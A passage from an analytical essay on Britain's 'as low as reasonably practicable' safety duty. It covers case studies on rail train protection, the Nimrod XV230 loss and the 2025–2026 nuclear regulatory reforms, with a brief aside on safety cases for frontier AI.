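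The public cannot treat permission to proceed as proof that a company has met the ALARP duty. According to the UK government, ONR may let a company pass a hold point despite judging that it is not fully compliant, after considering other factors such as the company's history. This can prevent a minor failing from stopping a large project.

### When no good practice exists

A company with a new technology may have no established practice to follow. It then has to work from first principles by identifying how the technology could hurt people, finding possible controls, and comparing the risk with the sacrifice each control would require.

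HSE told its major-hazard inspectors to expect caution from companies when the uncertainty is large or the worst accident could kill many people. In those cases, the company should adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. HSE applies the precautionary principle when two conditions are met. First, there is good reason to believe that serious harm could happen, even if it is unlikely, based on empirical evidence or a plausible explanation of how it would happen. Second, the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence.

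This approach stops a company from assigning a very low probability to an accident that nobody has studied and then rejecting every precaution as too expensive. But "reasonable at first sight" is arguably vague, and two inspectors might disagree about which explanations are plausible.

Nuclear regulators also ask for more evidence when a design is new. In *Leveraging international regulators' assessments*, ONR, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales explain when they will rely on work by regulators abroad. They say that novelty needs closer scrutiny because it makes risk estimates less certain. When ONR assessed the fuel for a proposed Holtec reactor, it mainly checked that the reactor would use the fuel within its proven limits, because many reactors already used that fuel design and American regulators had assessed it. This was only an early assessment, and anyone who builds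 a reactor in Britain must still produce a safety case for the site.

### Spaceflight

Britain has applied the ALARP duty to a young industry, commercial spaceflight. Under the Space Industry Act 2018, a company needs a licence to launch a rocket or run a spaceport, and must submit a safety case to get one. The regulator may grant the licence only if satisfied that the company has taken all reasonable steps to make the risk ALARP. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* explains how the regulator's staff should judge this. The guidance covers risks to workers and the public but not to the people on board.

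The government took its draft limits for individual risk from HSE's framework. For accidents that could kill several people, it also looked at countries with more launch experience. The United States, for example, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties is below 1 in 10,000.

A new rocket has no earlier version to improve on, so the comparison of risk and cost begins with an option already known to be reasonably practicable. The company must start its study of the options with the safest one, not the cheapest. This makes it harder to leave out an expensive safeguard without explaining why. If the full safeguard would cost too much, the company must consider adopting part of it, or using it only where the risk is especially high or the cost especially low.

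The company may count some lost business as a cost, such as the cargo capacity a rocket loses if it changes direction during flight. As in other industries, the company cannot argue that it is too small to afford a safeguard, or that the safeguard would make the project unprofitable. The regulator does not require a detailed cost-benefit analysis and, like HSE, will not accept one as the whole case. It will consider refusing a licence if the risk is intolerable.

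Commercial space launches were new to Britain, but the government could consult other countries' published limits and decades of experience. A technology that is new everywhere would be a harder test of the duty, because the government would have much less to consult.

### Reverse ALARP

A company might also try to use the gross disproportion test to justify removing a safeguard it already has, which safety engineers call "reverse ALARP". Suppose a factory spends £60,000 a year maintaining gas detectors that prevent £5,000 worth of harm a year, so the cost is 12 times the benefit. If the disproportion factor were 10 and good practice did not require detectors, a factory without them could refuse to install them. The owner argues that it should therefore be free to switch off the detectors it has.

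HSE normally rejects this argument. It compares the proposal with the plant as it is now, and switching off the detectors would increase the risk. HSE told its major-hazard inspectors to let companies relax controls only in exceptional cases. Its examples are cases where the danger itself has become smaller: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), from the offshore trade association OGUK, also includes a section on avoiding the practice.

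HSE's position is reasonable because the company has already paid for the safeguard, and years of use show that it is practicable. Estimates of accident frequency are also so rough that a company relying on them to remove one safeguard after another could end up with a much more dangerous plant than it expected.

The objection is that maintenance is a real cost, and that HSE's rule can treat two identical factories differently because one was more careful in the past. The rule may also discourage companies from installing optional safeguards that they could never remove. HSE reduces this problem by allowing a company to control a risk in a different way if the result is at least as safe as good practice. The factory could replace its old detectors with a cheaper system that worked equally well, but it could not switch the detectors off just to save the £60,000.

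## Refusing or overlooking a safety measure: train protection and the Nimrod aircraft

HSE makes it hard for a company to remove a safeguard it already has. Refusing a new one is easier, because the company can argue that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. British Rail made that argument in the 1990s about automatic train protection, and 38 people later died in two crashes that working equipment would probably have prevented. Before the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, by contrast, nobody weighed the cost of a safeguard, because the people responsible had recorded a lethal fire hazard as tolerable.

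### Clapham and the £14 million estimate

In December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction, in south London, and 35 people died. A technician had left a loose wire in the signalling, so a signal failed to turn red. Sir Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1989 that British Rail fit automatic train protection (ATP) across the network within five years. ATP protects against drivers who miss a red signal. It relies on the signals being right, so it would not have prevented the Clapham crash.

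An ATP computer on the train receives information from the track about the signals and speed limits ahead. It continually calculates the highest speed from which the train could stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver goes faster. Most British trains had only a warning horn, which the driver could cancel before carrying on.

British Rail tried automatic train protection (ATP) on the lines out of Paddington and Marylebone, then estimated in 1994 that a national system would cost about £14 million for each death prevented. The Health and Safety Commission advised against fitting ATP everywhere at that price, and ministers accepted the advice in 1995.

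The refusal passed the gross disproportion test, though not by a wide margin. If preventing a death was worth £1 million, the value HSE used in 2001, ATP cost 14 times its benefit, so even a disproportion factor of 10 would not have required it. But people may mind deaths in a train disaster more than the same number of deaths in separate road accidents. If British Rail had doubled the value to £2 million for that reason, ATP would have cost 7 times its benefit, and a factor of 10 would have required it.

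### The cheaper system

The industry developed the train protection and warning system (TPWS) instead. Equipment on the track at selected signals triggers the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast. TPWS does not supervise the train continuously, and the train may have only a short stretch of track beyond the signal in which to stop. A minister told the Lords that TPWS was effective up to about 75 miles an hour (Hansard, 2000). At the same braking rate, a train travelling at 100 miles an hour needs about 1.8 times the stopping distance of one travelling at 75.

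Fitting TPWS first also weakened the case for ATP, just as laying slabs over the suburban pipeline weakened the case for extra patrols. If TPWS already prevents two-thirds of the deaths that ATP would, and the price of ATP stays the same, the cost of ATP per death prevented rises from £14 million to £42 million.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express's warning horn was out of order, and its ATP equipment from the trial was switched off.

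Two years later, at Ladbroke Grove, a Thames Trains commuter train leaving Paddington passed a red signal and collided with an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed that signal at red eight times in about six years. Thames Trains had considered fitting ATP to its fleet but, like British Rail, concluded that the cost was too high.

Courts fined three rail companies under the 1974 Act over the two crashes, but none of the cases was about the national decision on ATP. The case against Thames Trains, for example, concerned driver training. Prosecutors enforced the duty against specific failings after people had died, and it was left to public inquiries to examine the refusal to fit ATP.

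The government asked Sir David Davies, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to recommend a national strategy, which he published in February 2000, according to Railway Gazette. He advised installing TPWS across the network as soon as possible and ATP on high-speed lines as the industry upgraded them. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, and John Uff, a barrister and engineer, then held a joint inquiry into train protection.

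Uff and Cullen found weaknesses in TPWS but concluded that its installation should continue, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*. They also wanted the government to require full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 kilometres (100 miles) an hour, as Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports. They accepted that full ATP would cost far more per death prevented than ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify, but recommended it, largely because the public expected it.

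ORR, the rail regulator, says that the industry had closed or addressed all 28 of the inquiries' recommendations on train protection before a later review of the lessons was commissioned. That is generous, because much of the fast network still relied on TPWS at the end of 2008.

### Was the refusal sound?

Defenders of the refusal can point out that rail was already by far the safest form of land transport, as Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* notes, and that few people died in train accidents in a typical year. The same money could have prevented many more deaths on the roads. The crashes alone do not prove that the estimate was wrong, because a sound decision can still have a bad outcome. Asquith held in *Edwards* that an employer must weigh risk against cost before the accident.

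The details of the crashes also support the defence. At Southall the company already had ATP on the train and needed a rule against running at full speed without it. The Thames train passed its red signal at about 40 miles an hour, well within the speeds TPWS can handle, so the cheaper system would probably have prevented the deadlier crash.

Critics can reply that an average from past accidents is a poor guide when a few disasters cause most of the deaths, because one crash more or fewer changes the estimate considerably. Near misses are a better guide because there are so many of them. According to Brightmine, train drivers were passing more than 500 signals at red every year, down from 771.

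A national average also obscures where the risk is highest. ATP might have been reasonably practicable on the crowded approach to Paddington, where some of the track already had the equipment, even if it was too expensive for a quiet branch line. The 1974 Act requires a company to consider that narrower measure separately. Thames Trains did consider it and still refused, which suggests that the method of calculation was as much at fault as its scale.

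The decision not to fit ATP everywhere looks defensible on these figures, but the delay in fitting an alternative is much harder to defend. When trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, ten years after Hidden's recommendation, most of the network had neither ATP nor TPWS. A company that shows one safeguard to be too expensive still has to look for a cheaper one and fit it promptly.

British Rail estimated both the risk and the cost, and it would have had to pay for train protection, so a low estimate of the risk suited it. A low estimate also suited the government, which was about to sell the railway. However, the Health and Safety Commission checked the case, and the figures were public, so people could argue about them for years. Counting how often trains passed each signal at red would have been the best way to test whether the national average hid higher risks at some signals.

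### Why regulations required TPWS outright

The government had already decided not to leave TPWS to each company's judgment. A few weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash, ministers laid the *Railway Safety Regulations 1999* before Parliament. The regulations required a train protection system by the end of 2003, and the industry agreed to finish early.

Privatisation explains much of this. One company, Railtrack, owned the track, and many others ran the trains. TPWS works only if both the track and the train have the equipment, so a train company that fitted it alone would have paid for something useless. Each company could have shown, correctly, that its own share of the work was not worth the money, and a common deadline solved that problem.

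The regulations kept the older test. They made TPWS the minimum, but required equipment that controls a train's speed throughout its journey wherever that was reasonably practicable. A company could therefore no longer use a cost-benefit analysis to refuse basic protection, though it could still use one to refuse ATP.

### The fire on Nimrod XV230

Unlike the railway's critics, the crew of Nimrod XV230 had no figure they could dispute. The aircraft, a maritime reconnaissance plane that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

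The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air low in the fuselage. The compartment around the pipe was out of the crew's reach and had no fire suppression system.

The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturers installed one hot pipe in about 1969, connected another to it in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused little alarm. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

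From September 2002, military regulations required a safety case for such aircraft. The Ministry of Defence was already preparing one for the Nimrod, and the work lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

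### How the hazard became "tolerable"

According to the review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the hot pipe as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of the open hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work.

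Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained open, and gave the impression that the job was complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully. The project team later worked through the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

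The leader of the project team told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", according to Army Technology. He accepted that a higher grade was correct and would have led to further action. The harm therefore came from the grade rather than from a dispute over money, because nobody reached the stage of pricing a safeguard.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident. If a fleet has a 1 in 50 chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault, it still has about a 55% chance of going 30 years without a loss. The fleet was also changing, as its aircraft were getting older and the wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan had increased the demands on them.

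### Who gained and who checked

BAE Systems benefited from finishing the safety case because it could then close the job. The project team benefited too, because a catastrophic hazard left open would have meant more work, more spending or fewer flights. The team's parent organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave wrote in his review, in a chapter reproduced by the air force veterans' association UKMAMS OBA, that safety had "slipped off the top of the agenda" while the ageing fleet needed more care.

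None of this proves that anyone lowered the grade of H73 to save money. Haddon-Cave's verdict on the safety case was "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and he said the ministry's underlying problems did not come from indifference. The incentives probably just gave nobody a reason to recheck a convenient answer.

The checks failed because each organisation relied on another. The ministry relied on the manufacturer's expertise and on an adviser who had not read the material. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". The team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the work.

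Simple steps would have exposed the error. Someone could have counted the open hazards before signing, or asked why the burst duct in 2004 had not changed the assessment. The ministry could also have consulted the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

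Engineers use zonal hazard analysis to find systems that are unsafe because they are too close together. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) describes how to do this on military aircraft. Finding such a hazard is only the first step. H73 was already on the list, but someone still needed to work out how fuel could reach the pipe and what would happen next.

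*Normalisation of Deviance*, an article by Pennington, points out that the review had no statutory powers, was based in ministry premises and used some ministry staff, though Pennington thought its conclusions showed its independence. A campaign website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the decline in airworthiness to 1998 and ignored earlier audits and warnings. The site is partisan, but if the decline did begin earlier, the budget cuts after 1998 explain less of it. Neither criticism affects the finding that nobody properly assessed H73.

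### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod was an extreme example of a common problem, which he called "paper safety". Military safety cases had become long documents that consultants wrote in back offices, sometimes without having seen the equipment. The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Many described an old aircraft as designed and left out decades of wear. Auditors checked compliance with the procedure but seldom asked whether the argument was right.

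The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case also made the mistake of setting out to show that the aircraft was safe, so they looked for evidence that it was. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised arguing instead that "the risks are controlled" and stating where they are not. Open hazards then become part of the argument, so a reader who finds 40% of the hazards open can see at once that the argument is incomplete.

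Lord Cullen had heard much the same about the railway after Ladbroke Grove. Witnesses told him that companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, that using outside consultants was "completely ineffective", and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice. The rail industry and the armed forces had different regulators and engineers, so the fault probably lies in the incentives, since a company needs a safety case to get permission and gets it sooner if the safety case is reassuring.

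Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable if people used them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". The ministry did not keep that name, but the Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, now devotes a chapter to the Nimrod's safety case and similar pitfalls.

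The ministry's procurement and support organisation, DE&S, also tightened its rules on ALARP. Its *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013) forbids operating equipment until its risks have been formally assessed, justified and declared tolerable and ALARP. If a permanent repair will take time, the equipment may stay in use under temporary controls, but only with a funded plan for the repair. Delaying the repair for purely financial reasons cancels the ALARP status.

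The rule about money addresses one of the pressures Haddon-Cave described. The requirement for a declaration protects less, because the project team had declared H73 tolerable. DE&S also lets the ministry count the loss of an essential military capability as a cost, and lets commanders exceed the ALARP limit for very short periods in an emergency. That may be unavoidable in war, but it means the organisation that wants to fly the aircraft also decides how much going without it would matter.

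Frontier developers have begun to adopt safety cases, and they too would be judging their own products. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that the current approach could lead to paper safety. They accept that researchers in the field test models rigorously and do not intend safety cases to be a formality. But they are concerned that most of the proposed safety cases start only once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test before release, but they rely mainly on decisions made during design to reduce the danger. A safety case that begins after those decisions can only justify them or recommend reversing them. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began in 2001, when the hot pipe had been in the fuselage for about 30 years.

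## Nuclear power: the charge that the duty demands too much

In the nuclear industry, the main complaint about ALARP is now that it makes companies spend heavily on reductions in risk too small to matter. A government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, made the fullest case for this in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published in November 2025. The taskforce concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was a central reason.

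Fingleton called the industry's safety record excellent and did not want to abolish the duty. He thought the tolerability framework could work very well if people applied it properly, but he complained that companies and inspectors had come to concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

### How the ratchet works

The taskforce said that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet. A company designing a reactor might add an extra filter because that is quicker than arguing with an inspector. When the next company submits a design, its inspector can cite the filter as relevant good practice. That company fits one too, perhaps a better one, and the standard rises again although nobody has found any new danger. HSE's objection to reverse ALARP then makes the filter hard to remove.

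The best evidence for the ratchet is a change to the Basic Safety Objectives, the levels at which nuclear inspectors stop pressing for improvements. In 2006 the inspectors lowered the objectives for radiation dose because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of radiation risk had not changed significantly.

Good practice can reasonably follow what companies can achieve, since a precaution that has become cheap has also become reasonably practicable. But a Basic Safety Objective is supposed to mark a broadly acceptable risk, which depends on how much harm a dose does. Fingleton is therefore right about these objectives, even by the framework's own logic.

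Companies could stop safety measures from piling up by refusing those that cost too much, but they rarely do. They worry about delay and about their reputation with the regulator, and an extra safeguard usually looks cheaper than a long argument. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to keep costs down. The consultants who write many of the safety cases profit from complexity. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected modular construction, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it, although the regulator said that nobody had asked.

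Companies also seldom have the figures they would need to win an argument, because they routinely calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk but few compare that with the cost. The law adds to the pressure, because nobody prosecutes a company for doing too much, while section 40 of the 1974 Act makes a company prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

### Doses far below natural background

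ONR's 2014 objective for the radiation dose to a person outside a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where radon gas seeps from the ground, the average is 8.3. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts, four times the annual objective. Fingleton's taskforce concluded that the objective was far too cautious.

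The comparison with background radiation is weaker than it looks. The model behind ONR's objective assumes a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. On that assumption, a dose of 2.7 millisieverts a year carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If a factory exposed its neighbours to that much radiation, HSE would consider the risk intolerable. People live with background radiation mostly because they cannot avoid it, so a much smaller dose may still be worth reducing if doing so is cheap.

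The taskforce also compared ONR's objective with practice abroad. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advises that one planned source should give a member of the public no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year. Canadian and Japanese operators typically use limits of 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts. These limits are ceilings for planning, and an operator who meets one must still reduce doses further where that is reasonable. ONR's objective, by contrast, is the level at which inspectors stop asking for further reductions. It is comparable with the foreign limits only if British companies treat it as a ceiling, which the taskforce says they do. ONR encouraged this by writing that its objectives "reflect modern standards and expectations".

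### The filters, the fuel pool and the £94 million

Two of the cases in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for Generic Design Assessment, where regulators examine a design before anyone builds it at a particular site. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency air filters to the ventilation systems for radioactive waste and fuel handling. The taskforce called the change expensive and said it cut emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

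If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters spared each neighbour at most 0.0001 millisieverts, or a 1 in 200 million yearly chance of fatal cancer. If 100,000 people benefited for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 deaths, worth £75,000 if preventing one death is worth £2.5 million. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company could have refused any filters that cost more than £750,000. The ICRP warns against adding up tiny doses because the model is so uncertain at such low doses, but the sum gives an idea of the scale. The taskforce did not give a price, but if the filters cost millions, the existing test already allowed the company to refuse them.

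The other dispute was about the pool for used fuel. In a boiling-water reactor the pool is high in the building, so a crane has to lower heavy containers of fuel a long way. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a lifting limit of 30 centimetres at Sizewell B, which is a different type of reactor. One inspector suggested alternatives including a second lifting system, a major redesign of the building, and ramps. One ramp needed a 230-metre structure, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. The taskforce thought these ideas were grossly disproportionate, and some more dangerous than the original design. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken a lot of time and money.

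In the third case, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, successfully argued for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection in a new facility. This saved about £94 million and nine months.

I don't think these cases show that the duty demands too much. Under the present law, the weapons establishment won its argument and Hitachi-GE eventually won its own over the fuel pool. Fingleton's taskforce wrote of costly measures that "far exceed ALARP requirements", in which case ALARP did not require them. But the cases do show that winning such an argument can be slow and expensive, and that many companies would rather pay for the filter than argue against it.

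It is also hard to know how typical the case studies are. The taskforce did not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. That is understandable, but outsiders cannot check the £94 million figure or hear the inspectors' side of the argument about the ramp.

### What recommendations 6, 7 and 8 would change

Recommendation 6 would make the government, not the regulators, responsible for defining tolerable risk in the nuclear industry. Ministers would also direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to.

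Suppose a plant gives each of 1,000 neighbours 0.015 millisieverts a year, and a £5,000 shield would halve the dose for the next 60 years. By ONR's model, the benefit would be worth about £56,000. At present an inspector would probably take no action, but the company would still have a legal duty to fit the shield. Under recommendation 6, ONR would have to presume that the company had already done enough. This would save companies from many pointless arguments, but it would also excuse them from some precautions that are worth the money. A direction to ONR would not amend the 1974 Act, so a court might still disagree.

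Under Recommendation 7, ONR and the Environment Agency would revise their numerical targets to match the government's definitions and international levels. Companies, rather than inspectors, would be responsible for identifying good practice, including practice from other hazardous industries. Had this applied in the dispute over the fuel pool, Hitachi-GE could have started from how boiling-water reactors abroad handle fuel. An inspector who preferred the Sizewell B limit would have had to explain why it was relevant to such a different design.

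Recommendation 8 would replace the gross disproportion test with one of proportionality, through regulations under the 1974 Act. A company would consider the type of hazard, its likelihood, how many people it could hurt and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution. It would also consider official guidance and whether the precaution might prevent "a desirable activity". That last factor closely follows the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider the same thing in negligence claims.

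Protective slabs on UKOPA's suburban pipeline, for example, would cost 3.4 times their benefit, so an operator that uses a factor of 10 has to lay them. Under recommendation 8, the operator could argue that spending £3.40 to get £1 worth of safety is out of proportion, and it might well win. The change could reach pipelines and other industries because the 1974 Act covers almost every workplace, and Nail saw important consequences for safety law well beyond the nuclear industry.

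Recommendation 8 would have little effect on the cases the taskforce complained about most. By its own account, the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 for a plant at the Basic Safety Level, the top of the tolerable band, but a factor of only 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. The complaints about tiny doses concern plants near or below the objective, where the calculation is already no longer tilted towards safety. The new test would mainly help operators whose risks are higher, for whom the extra weighting towards safety is much easier to defend.

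### The government's response

In its March 2026 reply, *Building our nuclear nation*, the government softened the recommendations about risk. Ministers promised an independent expert panel instead of defining tolerability themselves. The panel would report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry should apply the terms. Regulators would then implement its advice "as appropriate", and ministers would step in if the result fell short. The panel could not change the legal dose limits, the radiation model or HSE's framework itself.

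Ministers also decided to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the taskforce had wanted to replace it. They promised to consult by summer 2026, finalise any changes by the end of the year, and maintain the level of protection for workers and the public.

That last promise leaves little room to cut costs. If the legislation set a factor of 3 where companies now use 10, some compulsory precautions would become optional and protection would fall. If it confirmed 10, companies would gain certainty but save little money. The drafters will also need to word the test more carefully than the response did. The response described it as asking whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost, which is the wrong way round.

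The UK government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. At present an inspector cannot weigh a precaution against the country's need for the reactor. 39 Essex Chambers asked how far the reforms as a whole might weaken the regulator's independence. The question is fair because an inspector who has to think about growth may find it harder to tell a company to stop.

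### Regulatory Focus Levels

ONR published its draft principles on 27 July 2026, before receiving the expert panel's findings. The draft replaces Basic Safety Objectives with Regulatory Focus Levels and raises several of the figures. The last column of the table converts the new doses into risks at 5% per sievert, the same factor that produced the old off-site objective.

| Person and situation | 2014 objective (mSv) | 2026 draft level (mSv) | Yearly risk of fatal cancer at the new level |
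|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Anyone off the site, normal operation | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Person on the site, if a fault occurs | 0.1 | 0.5 | Depends on how often the fault occurs |
| Person off the site, if a fault occurs | 0.01 | 0.1 | Depends on how often the fault occurs |

If a new reactor gave its most exposed neighbour 0.06 millisieverts a year, that dose would be three times the level at which inspectors stop asking for improvements under the 2014 principles, but below the level proposed in the draft.

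The new off-site figure no longer fits HSE's definition of a broadly acceptable risk, because 1 in 200,000 is five times HSE's one in a million, though it is still only a twentieth of the limit for the public. ONR justified the figure on other grounds, including the doses people might receive around existing and modern plants, how accurately anyone can measure such small doses, and the 2017 radiation regulations. Those are sensible grounds for deciding how inspectors should spend their time, but they are less convincing as an account of what the public would regard as negligible, which the government had asked the panel to consider.

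ONR says the new levels are not targets for companies. The change of name will probably make little difference. Companies aimed for the old objectives because inspectors stopped asking questions once a plant met them, and they will have the same reason to aim for the new levels. The higher figures should matter more, because a designer aiming for 0.1 millisieverts can leave out equipment needed only to reach 0.02.

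### Progress since July 2026

The work on defining risk has fallen behind. At the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Wangmo reported that some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were by then more than 90 days late. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) records that a different panel, chaired by Lord Vallance, has met, but its job is to oversee the whole reform programme.

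As of early December 2026, there is no clear sign that the expert panel has reported, that the government has begun its consultation on gross disproportion, or that ONR has published its final principles, though any of these could have happened with little publicity. ONR had planned to finish its principles by the end of the year. According to *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026), the government was still aiming in late November to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

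Regulators have moved faster on changes that need no legislation. ONR told the Chancellor in September that it had issued new guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports. The Environment Agency warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms on top of its normal work. Staffing matters for the ratchet because, as Fingleton's taskforce found, a shortage of experienced staff leads to overcautious decisions. People who are unsure of their judgement tend to fall back on published guidance.

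ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026) describes the first joint reply from regulators and companies to the Chancellor, sent in November. The Chancellor had asked them to deal with excessive risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge established ways of working. A joint letter is an odd way to begin, because the taskforce wanted companies and inspectors to argue with each other more often, although they may well need to talk more too.

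### What the critics say

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had already conceded part of the charge in its evidence to the taskforce. It said it knew of cases in which industry or regulators had interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. It defended the framework itself and thought people needed to understand the law better. The taskforce's own cases fit that view quite well.

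Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against the new power station in Suffolk, saw less need for change. In its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), the group argued that nuclear regulation was already generally proportionate and that ONR was able to balance safety against the burden on companies. The group has little reason to make nuclear projects easier to build. The companies that supplied the taskforce's examples also had an interest, since they would save money if the rules changed.

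Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, researchers at the University of Sussex, made a broader attack in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that the government bases its case on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They also suspect that the government is responding to military pressure, because Britain spends more than £5 billion a year to sustain its submarine-building industry.

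Their point about trade-offs is strong. Fingleton's taskforce said it did not intend to weaken nuclear safety and expected safety to improve as companies put their effort where it did most good. That may prove true overall. But recommendation 8 makes a difference only if a company can refuse a precaution it must take today, and the people that precaution would have protected would then be a little less safe.

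The taskforce's best answer is that excessive caution can also hurt people. It calculated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing electricity from gas, which also pollutes the air. A precaution that delays such a reactor by a year might therefore do more harm than good. The same can happen within the nuclear industry, because each company has to reduce only the risks it controls and nobody has a duty to keep the total risk down. For instance, if safety work at a dockyard takes too long, the delay could make submarines less safe at sea.

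The strength of the argument about gas depends on what would replace the delayed reactor. Stirling and Johnstone complain that the government never compared nuclear power with alternatives they consider cheaper and faster. The taskforce did not make that comparison either, because it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. If wind farms could fill the gap, a year's delay would do much less harm than the 4.8 million tonnes suggests.

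### The American proposal

The United States may go much further. A July 2026 proposal would drop the duty in US radiation rules to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which ONR regards as broadly equivalent to ALARP, but keep the fixed limits on each person's dose. The ICRP's system requires both, and also requires any use of radiation to do more good than harm. Fingleton's taskforce had already noted a presidential order that pointed towards dropping ALARA.

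Supporters of the proposal argue that with a fixed limit, a company knows when it has done enough. Nobody has to argue about what is reasonable, and inspectors cannot keep raising the standard by, for example, asking for another filter. Some critics of ALARA also believe that very small doses do no harm, in which case money spent on reducing them is wasted. The ICRP admits that the effects of low doses are uncertain, but it and the British authorities still consider the present model the best available for protecting the public.

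But these doubts concern very low doses, such as 0.02 millisieverts, so they are a poor reason to remove the duty at every dose up to the limit, as the proposal would. American workers may receive up to 50 millisieverts a year, two and a half times the British limit. By ONR's model, that is a 1 in 400 yearly chance of a fatal cancer. If a cheap shield would cut a worker's dose from 40 millisieverts to 10, a company without an ALARA duty could leave it out.

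The British draft deals with the same complaint more carefully. Inspectors would stop pressing a company once doses were very low, though its legal duty would still apply above and below that level. But reaching that level would not protect the company in court, so a nervous company may keep buying filters.

### Where the duty stops

ALARP limits what a company must do in any single decision, but the limit is not permanent, so a company that has done enough today may have to do more in five years. HSE intended this, and it is much of the reason the duty can keep up with new technology.

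The duty depends on companies being willing to refuse precautions that cost too much. When a company argues its case successfully, the next company and its inspector can learn from the result. If companies always give in, good practice comes to include every precaution that any company has accepted. ONR could slow this build-up without any new law by publishing the refusals it accepts, with reasons, so that the next designer of a boiling-water reactor would know that it did not need a 230-metre ramp.

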